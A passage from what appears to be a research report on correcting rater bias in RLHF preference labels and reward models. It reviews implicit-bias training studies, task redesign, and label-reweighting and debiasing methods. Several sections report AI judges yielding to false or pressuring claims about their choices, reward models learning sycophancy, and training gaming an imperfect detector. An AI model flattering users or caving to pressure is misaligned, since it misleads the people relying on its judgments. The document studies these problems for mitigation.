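| Learned to fake the test | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Read the rescue story | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Planned to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Practised the IAT with admired Black and notorious White people | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Played dodgeball with Black teammates against White cheats | 0.39 | 0.09 |
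| Imagined Black friends and White enemies after a nuclear war | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Read and wrote in favour of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Counted pairings of Black faces with good words | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Saw Black faces with good words and White faces with bad ones | 0.15 | 0.01 |

None of the later effects met the team's threshold for statistical significance. The plan to think "good" came closest, but the researchers thought it was probably a false positive because they had run so many tests.

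The largest immediate effect came from people who were cheating on the test, so a lower score straight after training is poor evidence of a changed attitude. Five of the other eight interventions also told participants what to think during the test, for example to keep the story in mind or to think "Black = Good". Participants didn't get these instructions in the second session. Scores may have gone back up partly because people stopped following the instructions, and the experiment didn't test whether repeating them would still work.

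A company that tested its raters only before and after training could easily overestimate the training's effect. In the larger study, the control group's average score fell from 0.58 to 0.48 with no intervention, and was still 0.48 at the follow-up. Over the same period, the average among people who read the rescue story fell from 0.58 to 0.43. Without a control group, the company would report an improvement of 0.15, although two-thirds of that also occurred in people who had no training.

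Lai and colleagues found no sign that people who came back sooner had kept more of the effect, and concluded that it faded within a day or so. This doesn't show whether it would last through an eight-hour shift. Because of an emailing mistake, 91 participants in the first study took the second test within an hour of the first session, but that is only about nine people per condition.

Replication Index's *defund implicit bias research* (2020) argues that most of the variance in implicit bias scores is measurement error, which complicates attempts to change them. This is a good reason to be cautious about individual scores, but random error would shrink the measured effects on both occasions, so it can't explain the drop from 0.52 to 0.07.

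### What the scores returned to

The larger study is the 18-campus experiment from the bias-of-crowds debate. Vuletich and Payne (2019) reanalysed it in *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias* and found that the campus averages had returned to their earlier levels, but individual students' scores had not. This is evidence against the idea that each student went back to a fixed attitude. The campus averages were also related to markers of structural inequality. Vuletich and Payne concluded that the test reflected biases in the students' surroundings, which the interventions hadn't changed.

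Connor and Evers's objection applies here too, since stable attitudes measured badly would produce much the same pattern. But students on the same campus had been randomly assigned to different interventions, and the differences between the groups had disappeared, so the interventions' effects didn't seem to last under either interpretation.

If raters' surroundings restore the bias, there is little point in training them and then sending them back to the same guidelines and screen. Changing the guidelines or the screen might work better, and a company has far more control over those than a university has over a campus, though the company has no control over where its raters live.

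### Do lower scores change behaviour?

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants. It used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that no study has tested side by side, as long as studies have compared both with the same third procedure.

Procedures that gave people a goal of being less biased lowered implicit scores by 0.29 standard deviations, and procedures that directly weakened an association lowered them by 0.23. These modest figures are probably too high, because studies with non-significant results seemed to be missing from the literature. Of the procedures meant to reduce bias, only direct weakening had a significant effect on behaviour, a small one of 0.10 standard deviations. The analysis found no evidence that changes in implicit scores led to changes in behaviour.

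We would expect roughly this from the weak link between scores and behaviour. The rescue story, the best honest intervention, had an immediate effect of 0.52. If IAT scores correlate at 0.10 with raters' lean towards a prestigious dialect, and the whole correlation is causal, the story would reduce that lean by 0.052 standard deviations. In the earlier screening example, the favoured dialect's share of wins would fall from 55% to 54.7%.

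Forscher and colleagues acknowledge that noisy measures could have hidden a real causal link. Only 63 samples had the data needed to test for a link to behaviour. They also found that procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour by 0.39 while barely affecting implicit scores. Threatening raters is not a serious option, but the result shows that behaviour can change without a change in the score. A company that wants to know whether its training works should therefore check raters' labels rather than their IAT results.

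The same review contains little evidence about long programmes. Only 3% of the samples underwent procedures that took more than one session, fewer than 7% were followed over time, and 82% consisted entirely of university students.

### Longer programmes and workplace training

The best-known longer programme treats prejudice as a habit that people can break with effort. In *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias*, Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012) taught students about implicit bias and gave them strategies to practise in daily life. The students' IAT scores fell over the 12-week study, while the control group's did not.

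*Breaking the prejudice habit* (Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with 292 people but didn't replicate the training's effect on scores, which fell in the control group as well. However, trained participants were still more concerned about discrimination two weeks later, and in a subsample contacted after two years, they were more likely to object publicly to an essay that endorsed racial stereotyping. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for training, but objecting to someone else's prejudice is much easier than noticing your own during a rating task.

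Workplace trials of bias training have been disappointing. Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, tested a short course on 3,016 employees of a global company and tracked real decisions for up to 20 weeks. Groups that had been less supportive of women improved their attitudes but not their behaviour. The few changes in behaviour came mostly from groups that already strongly supported women. Lai and Lisnek (2023) followed 3,764 American police officers through a day-long course on implicit bias. The officers knew more about bias for at least a month, but the course did not lastingly increase their concern about it or their use of strategies against it.

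So the third premise is nearly true of one-off training. A company that gives its raters only an hour-long course when they join has no good reason to expect fairer labels six months later.

### A rater only has to be fair while rating

A training effect that lasts only an hour might be enough for raters. They have to judge fairly during a shift, and they work on a website where the company can show a message before any comparison, so it can renew the effect every hour. Such a short effect would be useless to a police department, whose training has to influence officers for years in situations that no trainer can see.

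The most relevant experiment is on hate speech labelling. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that raters for several widely used datasets tended to judge tweets in African American English as more toxic. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, the raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

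The message may have worked by correcting a misunderstanding, since a word that is an insult in one dialect can be friendly in another. If so, it would still help the company, but a general warning about prejudice might not work as well as specific information about the text. Some raters may also have become too lenient and excused abusive tweets. To find out, researchers would have to include tweets that speakers of the dialect had already judged.

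Researchers have also tried reminders on political topics. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed measuring bias by comparing crowd workers' opinions with how they labelled statements on the same topics. In a 2019 follow-up, they found that workers with strong opinions gave biased labels even when they were experienced. They tested several remedies, including reminding workers to be aware of their own bias, and concluded that the bias could be reduced.

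These results support the idea that a reminder has a short-lived effect, but they don't show that repeating the reminder renews it. No published study appears to have given the same raters the same reminder over several weeks and checked whether it kept working.

Raters may stop noticing repeated reminders about bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reminder removes half of a bias at first and its effect declines steadily to nothing over four hours. A single reminder at the start of an eight-hour shift would remove about 12% of that day's bias. Hourly reminders would remove about 44% if each worked as well as the first, but about 23% if each were 20% weaker than the one before. That lower figure would keep falling the next day unless the reminders regained their effect overnight. A company would need to know the real numbers before relying on reminders.

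Raters may also overcorrect. If a reminder changes a lean of 0.2 towards standard English into one of 0.1 towards the dialect, the dialect version will win 52.5% of comparisons between equally good answers. This could easily happen. In earlier research cited in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people sometimes deliberately overrode their own judgement when they thought their answers would shape a learning system.

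To test whether reminders wear off or make raters overcorrect, a company could randomly assign raters to work with or without them. It could then hide matched pairs, in which only one response is in standard English, among the raters' ordinary comparisons. If reminders cut the share of raters choosing standard English from 55% to 52.5%, the company would need about 6,200 independent labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would need that many for each period it tested separately, such as the first and last hours of a shift or the first and eighth weeks of a job. If raters who got reminders chose standard English well under half the time, that would show they were overcorrecting.

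### Changing the question

Raters see the question before every choice, so it works like a reminder. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how much its wording matters with a simple computer game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. The vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Participants compared pairs of short paths. They could reasonably prefer a path that stops to collect a coin, because it may be ahead on points so far, or one that heads straight for the destination, because it shows better decisions.

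The researchers compared the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" with two others, using nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards the path with more points so far. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the intended direction. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question designed to promote one standard significantly shifted choices towards a different one. Companies should therefore test a new question before using it to collect 100,000 comparisons.

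Training had larger effects. Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two standards, practised with feedback, and then followed that standard much more closely than untrained participants did. When other participants had to apply the training to a new game about a spaceship, it worked only for the simpler standard, adding up points. The researchers suspect that the harder standard, judging the quality of the decisions, tired people, and participants trained on it did report more trouble concentrating. But untrained participants already tended to judge paths this way, so there was also less room for improvement.

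These experiments are small, and the statistical tests seem to have treated each comparison as a separate observation, even though each group's hundreds of comparisons came from only nine or ten people. This makes the results look more certain than they are. The game also had a correct scoring system, which participants learned in advance, and there was no social bias to overcome. Still, in contrast with implicit bias training, a few people learned to apply an explicit standard in one sitting, at least while the task stayed the same. It may be easier to teach raters exactly what to look for than to make them less prejudiced.

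However, following a standard closely doesn't guarantee a good model. The people trained to count points did so reliably, but their labels produced a worse reward function (the game's equivalent of a reward model) than the untrained group's labels.

### Changing the task instead of the rater

Some changes to the task could reduce bias without changing raters' attitudes. In experiments where crowd workers judged criminal defendants, Duan, Ho and a co-author found that task design significantly affected how strict the workers were. When workers strongly favoured defendants of their own race, the design could also affect how fairly they treated different groups. The effects depended partly on traits of the workers, such as how inclined they were to question an intuitive answer, so a design that helps one pool of raters may not help another.

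In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues warn that biases such as anchoring (relying too much on the first number or answer you see) usually go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. A company can use their 12-item checklist to decide where to look, but the checklist doesn't measure how large the bias is.

Hiding irrelevant cues, such as names, stops them from influencing raters. Companies can hide which model wrote an answer, randomise the order and format both answers the same way. But hiding information can backfire when people had been using it to make allowances. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) studied French firms that had volunteered for a trial of anonymous applications. Firms that received CVs without names became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. One explanation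 is that recruiters had been more forgiving of gaps in a CV when they could see that the candidate belonged to a minority. The volunteers were also probably fairer than most firms to begin with.

Sap's experiment helped by telling raters about dialect, whereas blinding hides it. Which is better depends on what raters are judging. They need to know the dialect to judge whether a phrase is abusive, but not to judge which of two answers about mortgages has the right interest rate. Dialect is also harder to hide than a name because it runs through the whole text, so a company would have to rewrite the answers, which may change their meaning. And if raters never compare answers in different dialects, their labels can't correct a bias that the reward model already has from pretraining.

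**Fixing the criteria first**

In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), people choosing a police chief gave more weight to whichever qualification the male applicant had, street experience or education. Participants in Norton's hiring experiment shifted their justifications in the same way. The discrimination disappeared when Uhlmann and Cohen's participants committed to criteria before learning the applicants' gender. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most training, but it comes from single hypothetical decisions.

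A company could do something similar by deciding that accuracy counts more than tone and having raters confirm this before they see the answers. It would have to choose the criteria carefully, because a criterion like "sounds professional" could penalise a dialect even if every rater applied it consistently.

Scoring qualities separately can reduce the effect of a rater's bias, but not if the bias lowers every score equally. Suppose raters score accuracy, clarity and tone, and the company weights them at 60%, 30% and 10%. If a rater who dislikes a dialect takes one point off for tone, the total falls by only 0.1. If the rater also takes a point off for accuracy and clarity, it falls by a full point.

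There is good evidence that raters' impression of one quality can affect their scores for another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive AI answers were and had people check them for specific kinds of error. Assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people thought they saw, even though they judged factual accuracy in a separate question. Separate scores are still useful for finding where a bias enters. For example, if raters score an answer lower for accuracy when it is written in a dialect but otherwise identical, the dialect has biased their judgment of accuracy.

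A question such as "Does the answer state the correct interest rate?" leaves less room for prejudice than "Which answer is better?" because the rater has less discretion. Such questions work only for qualities that someone can check, not for whether an answer is kind or well written.

A simpler change is to let raters declare a tie, which would at least spare people with no opinion from having to invent one. Suppose raters choose the standard English version of equally good answers 55% of the time, and 60% of them would call it a tie if they could. If dialect had been swaying everyone equally, the remaining 40% would still split 55 to 45, and standard English's share would fall to 52%, counting each tie as half a win for each side. But if the people who would declare a tie had been choosing at random, the other 40% must have been choosing standard English 62.5% of the time, and its share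 would stay at 55%. A company could find out which is true by offering the tie option to a random half of its raters.

Companies can also change who judges each answer. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023) gives preliminary evidence that combining judgements from different kinds of people may reduce political bias in labels. This makes sense where biases point in opposite directions, as political biases often do, but mixing conservatives and liberals won't remove a preference for standard English that both groups share.

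## Correcting the labels and the reward model

If training the raters and redesigning the task leave some bias, a company can try to correct it mathematically in the labels or the reward model. This doesn't require changing anyone's attitudes, so the third premise of the sceptical argument doesn't apply. But the company must first decide which influences count as bias, and most methods also require knowing roughly how large the bias is.

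### Removing a named feature

The simplest correction subtracts the feature's effect from the reward model's score:

Corrected score = score − c × z

For dialect, z is 1 if the answer is in standard English and 0 if it isn't, and c is the company's estimate of the effect of standard English on the score. Suppose the true effect is 0.2, so that an answer in standard English wins 55% of comparisons with equally good answers that aren't.

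| Assumed effect (c) | Remaining gap | Wins for standard English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 47.5% |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 45% |

If the lean is 0.2, subtracting 0.2 removes the bias, but a company that wrongly assumes 0.4 ends up with a bias of the same size in the other direction. The earlier matched-pair test with 1,200 labels estimated the lean at between 0.09 and 0.31, so after subtracting 0.2, standard English could get anywhere from 47% to 53% of the wins. The company also has to measure the effect in the reward model, where it may be larger than in the raters.

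Subtraction assumes that the feature adds the same amount to every score. An extra 100 words might raise the score of a short answer a lot and that of a long one hardly at all. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, developed a method called DIR that doesn't need this assumption. For length, it works like this:

1. For each preference label, software records whether the rater chose the longer answer.
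2. A small classifier tries to guess this from the reward model's internal representation of the two answers.
3. Training adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the raters' choices well but gives the classifier as little help as possible.
4. The classifier trains again on the new representation, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model minimises:

Total penalty = preference penalty + w × information about the feature

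The preference penalty is the usual Bradley-Terry one. The second term measures how much better the classifier predicts a pair's own feature than a feature drawn at random from another pair. The company chooses w, which sets how much accuracy it will give up to hide the feature.

DIR almost eliminated a planted formatting bias. Li and colleagues planted a small number of labels favouring bold text and lists, after which an ordinary reward model scored the bold version higher in 89.0% of test pairs and the list version higher in 92.5%. With DIR, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%. Li and colleagues also planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly in preferred answers. When they later added the phrase to worse answers, the reward model with DIR chose the better answer more often than an ordinary one, for example 88.6% of the time against 82.6%. The fixed phrase used in this test is much easier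 to recognise than real flattery, however.

The result for length was much weaker. The correlation between length and score fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, although that was the lowest correlation among the methods compared. The preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the reward model's bias toward length can't simply be copied from the raters' choices.

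DIR also assumes that the feature has no bearing on an answer's quality, which is reasonable for bold text but not for length. A reward model with no information about length couldn't learn that a four-word answer to a question about mortgages is too short.

Other methods edit a finished reward model instead of retraining it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds the neurons whose activity correlates strongly with one of five unwanted features, then fixes that activity at its median value. The edited models did better on standard tests. This takes little compute, but *BiasReducer* (2026) points out that existing editing methods apply a fixed correction to a bias named in advance, so they can correct too much or too little.

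### Adding matched examples

A company can also add training examples that contradict the bias, instead of changing the score. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) tried this for length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They took about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers at different lengths without changing their meaning. They counted a reward model's preference as biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed it, which happened for 47% of the pairs. The figure for a whole dataset would probably be different, because they had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was longer.

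The reward model might prefer a 300-word answer to a 100-word one, but switch once GPT-4o-mini has cut the longer answer to 100 words. In such cases, Kim and colleagues added an example in which the original 100-word answer beats the shortened one. They also added pairs of equal length in which one answer had worse content, which brought the total to about 412,000 examples. The method assumes that a rewrite can change length without changing content, and that any preference between answers of equal length reflects their content.

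They then tested the reward model on pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On RewardBench, the general test, accuracy went from 49% to 51%. The correction removed most of the preference for length, but the model still wasn't much good at recognising better answers.

Oddly, the language model trained with the corrected reward model did improve. Its win rate against another chatbot was 37% on an automatic test that adjusts for length, compared with 19% for a language model trained with the uncorrected reward model. Its answers were also about 45% shorter.

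Bharadwaj and colleagues used a simpler method on the five features they had tested. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. Training on these examples reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was in vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1.

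Disagreement rose for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Before the correction, the reward models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was weaker, so the extra examples overcorrected. Overcorrection is likely with this method because it adds the feature only to losing answers, which trains a reward model to penalize lists when the aim is usually to make it ignore them.

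To teach a reward model that a feature such as dialect is irrelevant, a company could add matched pairs with half the labels favouring each version, but this only dilutes the bias. If 1,000 labels on dialect pairs split 55 to 45 in favour of standard English, adding 1,000 evenly split labels reduces standard English's share to 52.5%, and adding 9,000 reduces it to 50.5%. Adding 1,000 labels that split 45 to 55 would cancel the bias, but the company would have to know the size of the bias to choose that split.

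### Giving some labels less weight

A company might not know which feature is causing trouble, but suspect that some labels are less trustworthy than others. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's part of the training penalty by a reliability score:

Total penalty = sum over raters of (reliability × that rater's penalty)

The score would combine the rater's consistency over time, across different wordings of a question, and across different orders of the answers. Like filtering, this reduces the influence of careless raters but not of consistently biased ones.

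Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from how raters agree with each other. Their method assumes that each pair has a true preference that nobody observes. It estimates how often each rater gives each possible label when the first answer is truly better, when the second is, and when they tie. It then combines the raters' votes:

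Chance that A is better ∝ share of pairs where A is better × each rater's chance of giving their label if A is better

For example, two raters who are right 60% of the time choose B, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses A. Ignoring ties, the probability of these votes is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if B is better. Starting from even odds, A therefore has an 80% chance of being better, even though most raters chose B. The method uses these new estimates to recalculate each rater's reliability, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

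The method also gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The difference is modest, because an evenly split pair still gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues report that the method does better on alignment tests than standard training.

This approach could make a shared bias worse. If four raters out of five mark down a dialect, the calculation will tend to treat their view as the truth and the fifth rater as unreliable. It will also give extra weight to the pairs on which all the raters share the prejudice.

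*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a separate weight for every comparison:

Chance of the observed label = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the true preference matches the label. At p = 1 the label counts as given, at 0.5 it is ignored, and at 0 it is reversed. If p could vary freely for each label, the formula could fit any data, so the method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalises the rest. It could plausibly detect a few labels that conflict with the rest of the data, but not a 55/45 lean, which can't be traced to particular labels.

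**Using an AI judge to set the weights**

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have an AI judge look at each label and estimate the chance, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The weight is:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(k × (D − θ)))

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a label must be before it loses much weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. For example, with θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.05 and one with D = 0.2 gets 0.95. The weight multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, so at the start of training, three labels with D = 0.8 together change the scores much less than one label with D = 0.2.

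Horter and colleagues tested the weights on questions designed to trigger well-known errors. In one, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A language model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before this training and 1.8% after being trained on these labels in the usual way. When trained with the weights, it was right 67.6% of the time.

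That is an impressive recovery from very bad labels, but the task was much easier than correcting a dialect bias. Every question had a right answer, and no real raters took part. Horter and colleagues studied cognitive biases rather than social ones, so they left out stereotyping. They also used 20 solved examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there.

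The method's success depended on how well its judge could detect each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time.

For dialect, even a judge that flagged every label favouring standard English in equally good pairs would have to give those labels the right weight. If 55 of every 100 labels on these pairs favoured standard English, counting each flagged label as 0.82 of a label would produce an even split. Counting each as 0.5 would leave standard English with only 38% of the total weight, a bigger bias than the original and in the opposite direction.

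### Replacing raters with AI judges

A company could also replace human raters with an AI judge that chooses between the answers. AI judges don't get tired or leave after two weeks, but they also have biases. The ones tested earlier favored bold text and flattery more than people did. If a single judge provides all the labels, its biases affect every label, and there are no other judges whose different biases could offset them.

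Wu followed the choice-blindness experiment on people with a similar one on 15 AI models from eight companies. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then calmly and falsely told the model that it had chosen the other answer, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

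Some models seemed to rely on their earlier explanations to catch false claims. When Wu had them first give a choice without an explanation, four of the 15 accepted significantly more false claims. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all the false claims.

Social pressure worked far better than deception. Wu correctly told the models which answer they had chosen, but said the other was much better and they should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the 13 models with usable data.

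In ordinary labelling nobody argues with the judge, so the 91% figure doesn't apply to AI judges' labels in general. The finding does matter if the judge's instructions reveal which answer someone else preferred, and it could matter if a user states an opinion in the conversation under review. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

**Implicit associations in AI models**

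Several researchers have adapted the IAT for AI. The model gets a shuffled list of words, such as "salary" and "children", and must write a man's or a woman's name next to each. The score is:

Score = share of career words given the man's name + share of family words given the woman's name − 1

A fully stereotyped response scores 1, an even one scores 0, and a fully reversed one scores −1. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) used this test on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and compared models that answered immediately with models that first reasoned step by step.

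| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning removed over two-thirds of the measured bias in GPT and Claude and made no significant difference in the other models. The GPT comparison is between two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Reasoning had no effect on similar associations without social content, such as the negative connotation of the word "cause". Perhaps reasoning helps these models detect well-known stereotypes. If so, it might not help with a bias they don't detect.

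Other tests suggest that asking an AI judge directly is a poor way to check it for bias. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender" in an association test. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of Dutch street language, larger and newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the strongest stereotypes. Naming the ethnic groups made the bias worse.

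AI can also have different biases from people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that five models were less swayed by prestige than people were, but more inclined to see victims as morally good. Replacing people with AI may therefore reduce some biases and increase others.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that preference training teaches models to give the unbiased answer while the biased association still drives their decisions. The paper also argues that cleaner data is unlikely to be enough, because models exaggerate human biases and develop some that aren't in the data. It proposes a public register of AI biases based on indirect tests. Its claim that bias often worsens in newer models fits the Dutch results, but less well with the large drops that Apsel and Jones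 found.

Nobody has shown how well an AI judge's association score predicts preference labels, and the same is true of a human rater's IAT score. But a company can test an AI judge much more thoroughly than a person. It could give the judge 9,600 matched pairs in an afternoon and measure its lean towards standard English to within about one percentage point. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the judge or its instructions.

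### Keeping training from enlarging the bias

Any bias that remains after these corrections can still grow in the last stage of training. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.2 turned an even split into 88 to 12. An error in the correction can grow too. If the company subtracted 0.4 instead of 0.2, standard English would fall to 12%.

How much a bias grows depends on the starting model. The same gap that raises the rate of a behaviour from 50% to 88% raises it from 1% to only about 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that sycophancy hardly grows when the starting model is confident in the correct answer and rarely agrees with a false belief.

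The highest scores also matter more than the average when training strongly favors high-scoring answers. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers score 0, the other 10% score 1, and every answer that corrects the user scores 0.3. The agreeing answers score lower on average (0.1), but strong training will still increase agreement because it favors the few answers that score 1.

Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' choices, a reward model trained on those choices will favour agreement with the user only if the average log-odds of raters preferring agreement is positive. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is then slightly negative, and the reward model will slightly favour correction. A company that only counted the pairs in which most raters preferred agreement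 would expect the opposite.

They also derive a correction for the last stage. It subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief:

Penalty = λ × log(M₁ / M₀), or zero if that is negative

As before, λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. M₁ is the average of exp(score/λ) over the agreeing answers the starting model would write, and M₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher, the penalty on agreeing answers is 0.2. In the example with a few extreme scores, this penalty is about 0.47 when λ is 0.1, even though the agreeing answers score lower on average.

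Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that stops agreement with false beliefs from rising above its starting level. It doesn't reduce agreement below that level, so any sycophancy the model had before this stage remains. The same formula could apply to dialect, with standard English in place of agreement.

They haven't tested the correction in training, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. The method needs software that can recognise agreement, including the kind that tactfully leaves out an objection. It also requires knowing which of the users' beliefs are false. Training hard against an imperfect detector might just produce agreement that the detector misses.

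### How would anyone know that a correction worked?

Companies usually check a reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer raters chose. This test is surprisingly insensitive. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data after flipping some labels at random, then measured accuracy on about 8,500 unaltered pairs. The table gives the results for the smaller of two models.

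| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs where the model's choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not by how much, and random label errors mostly narrow the gap between the scores rather than reverse it. Wu found that the average gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

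Which labels were wrong also mattered. Flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed the smaller model's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the flipped labels were on the clearest 30%. Raters are most likely to waver on close pairs, so real errors may do more harm than random ones.

A reward model's own scores can't reveal that its training labels are bad. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers. Even the model trained with half its labels flipped, which makes them pure noise, gave its picks higher scores as the number of answers grew. A reward model trained on the original labels scored those picks no higher than random ones.

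These flips had no consistent direction, and a systematic bias is even harder to detect because the test labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels. Suppose 2% of the test pairs contain two equally good answers, one in standard English and one in another dialect, and raters choose the standard English answer 55% of the time. A biased reward model that always prefers standard English matches 55% of the raters' choices on those pairs, while a corrected model with no preference matches 50%. Overall accuracy therefore falls by 0.1 points even though the correction worked.

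A company could test for the bias directly by scoring matched pairs, but even this can mislead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. The answers got shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and contained more factual errors on open-ended questions, while scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the length penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. One possible reason is that caveats take up words, so the penalty discouraged them.

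Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of existing answers can distinguish it from a real success or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. Training pushes the model towards new answers outside that set, and the side effects appear there. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success, though some of the methods may have worked.

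A convincing test of a dialect correction would therefore have several parts:

1. Score new matched pairs that played no part in the correction, and convert the gaps into probabilities. Standard English should win close to 50%, not 55% or 45%.
2. Train language models with the corrected and the uncorrected reward model, or have each pick the best of many answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two starting models.
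3. Compare the answers that result. The share in each dialect should have moved towards the company's standard, without unwanted changes in length, confidence, flattery or accuracy.
4. Ask people who didn't supply the training labels, including speakers of the dialect, which answers serve them better.

Wu's results suggest also training several reward models on the original labels and several on the corrected ones, then comparing their choices statistically. With five models on each side, a test of this kind detected even the 10% flips that barely showed up in accuracy. This check shows whether a correction changed the reward model's choices, but not whether it improved them.
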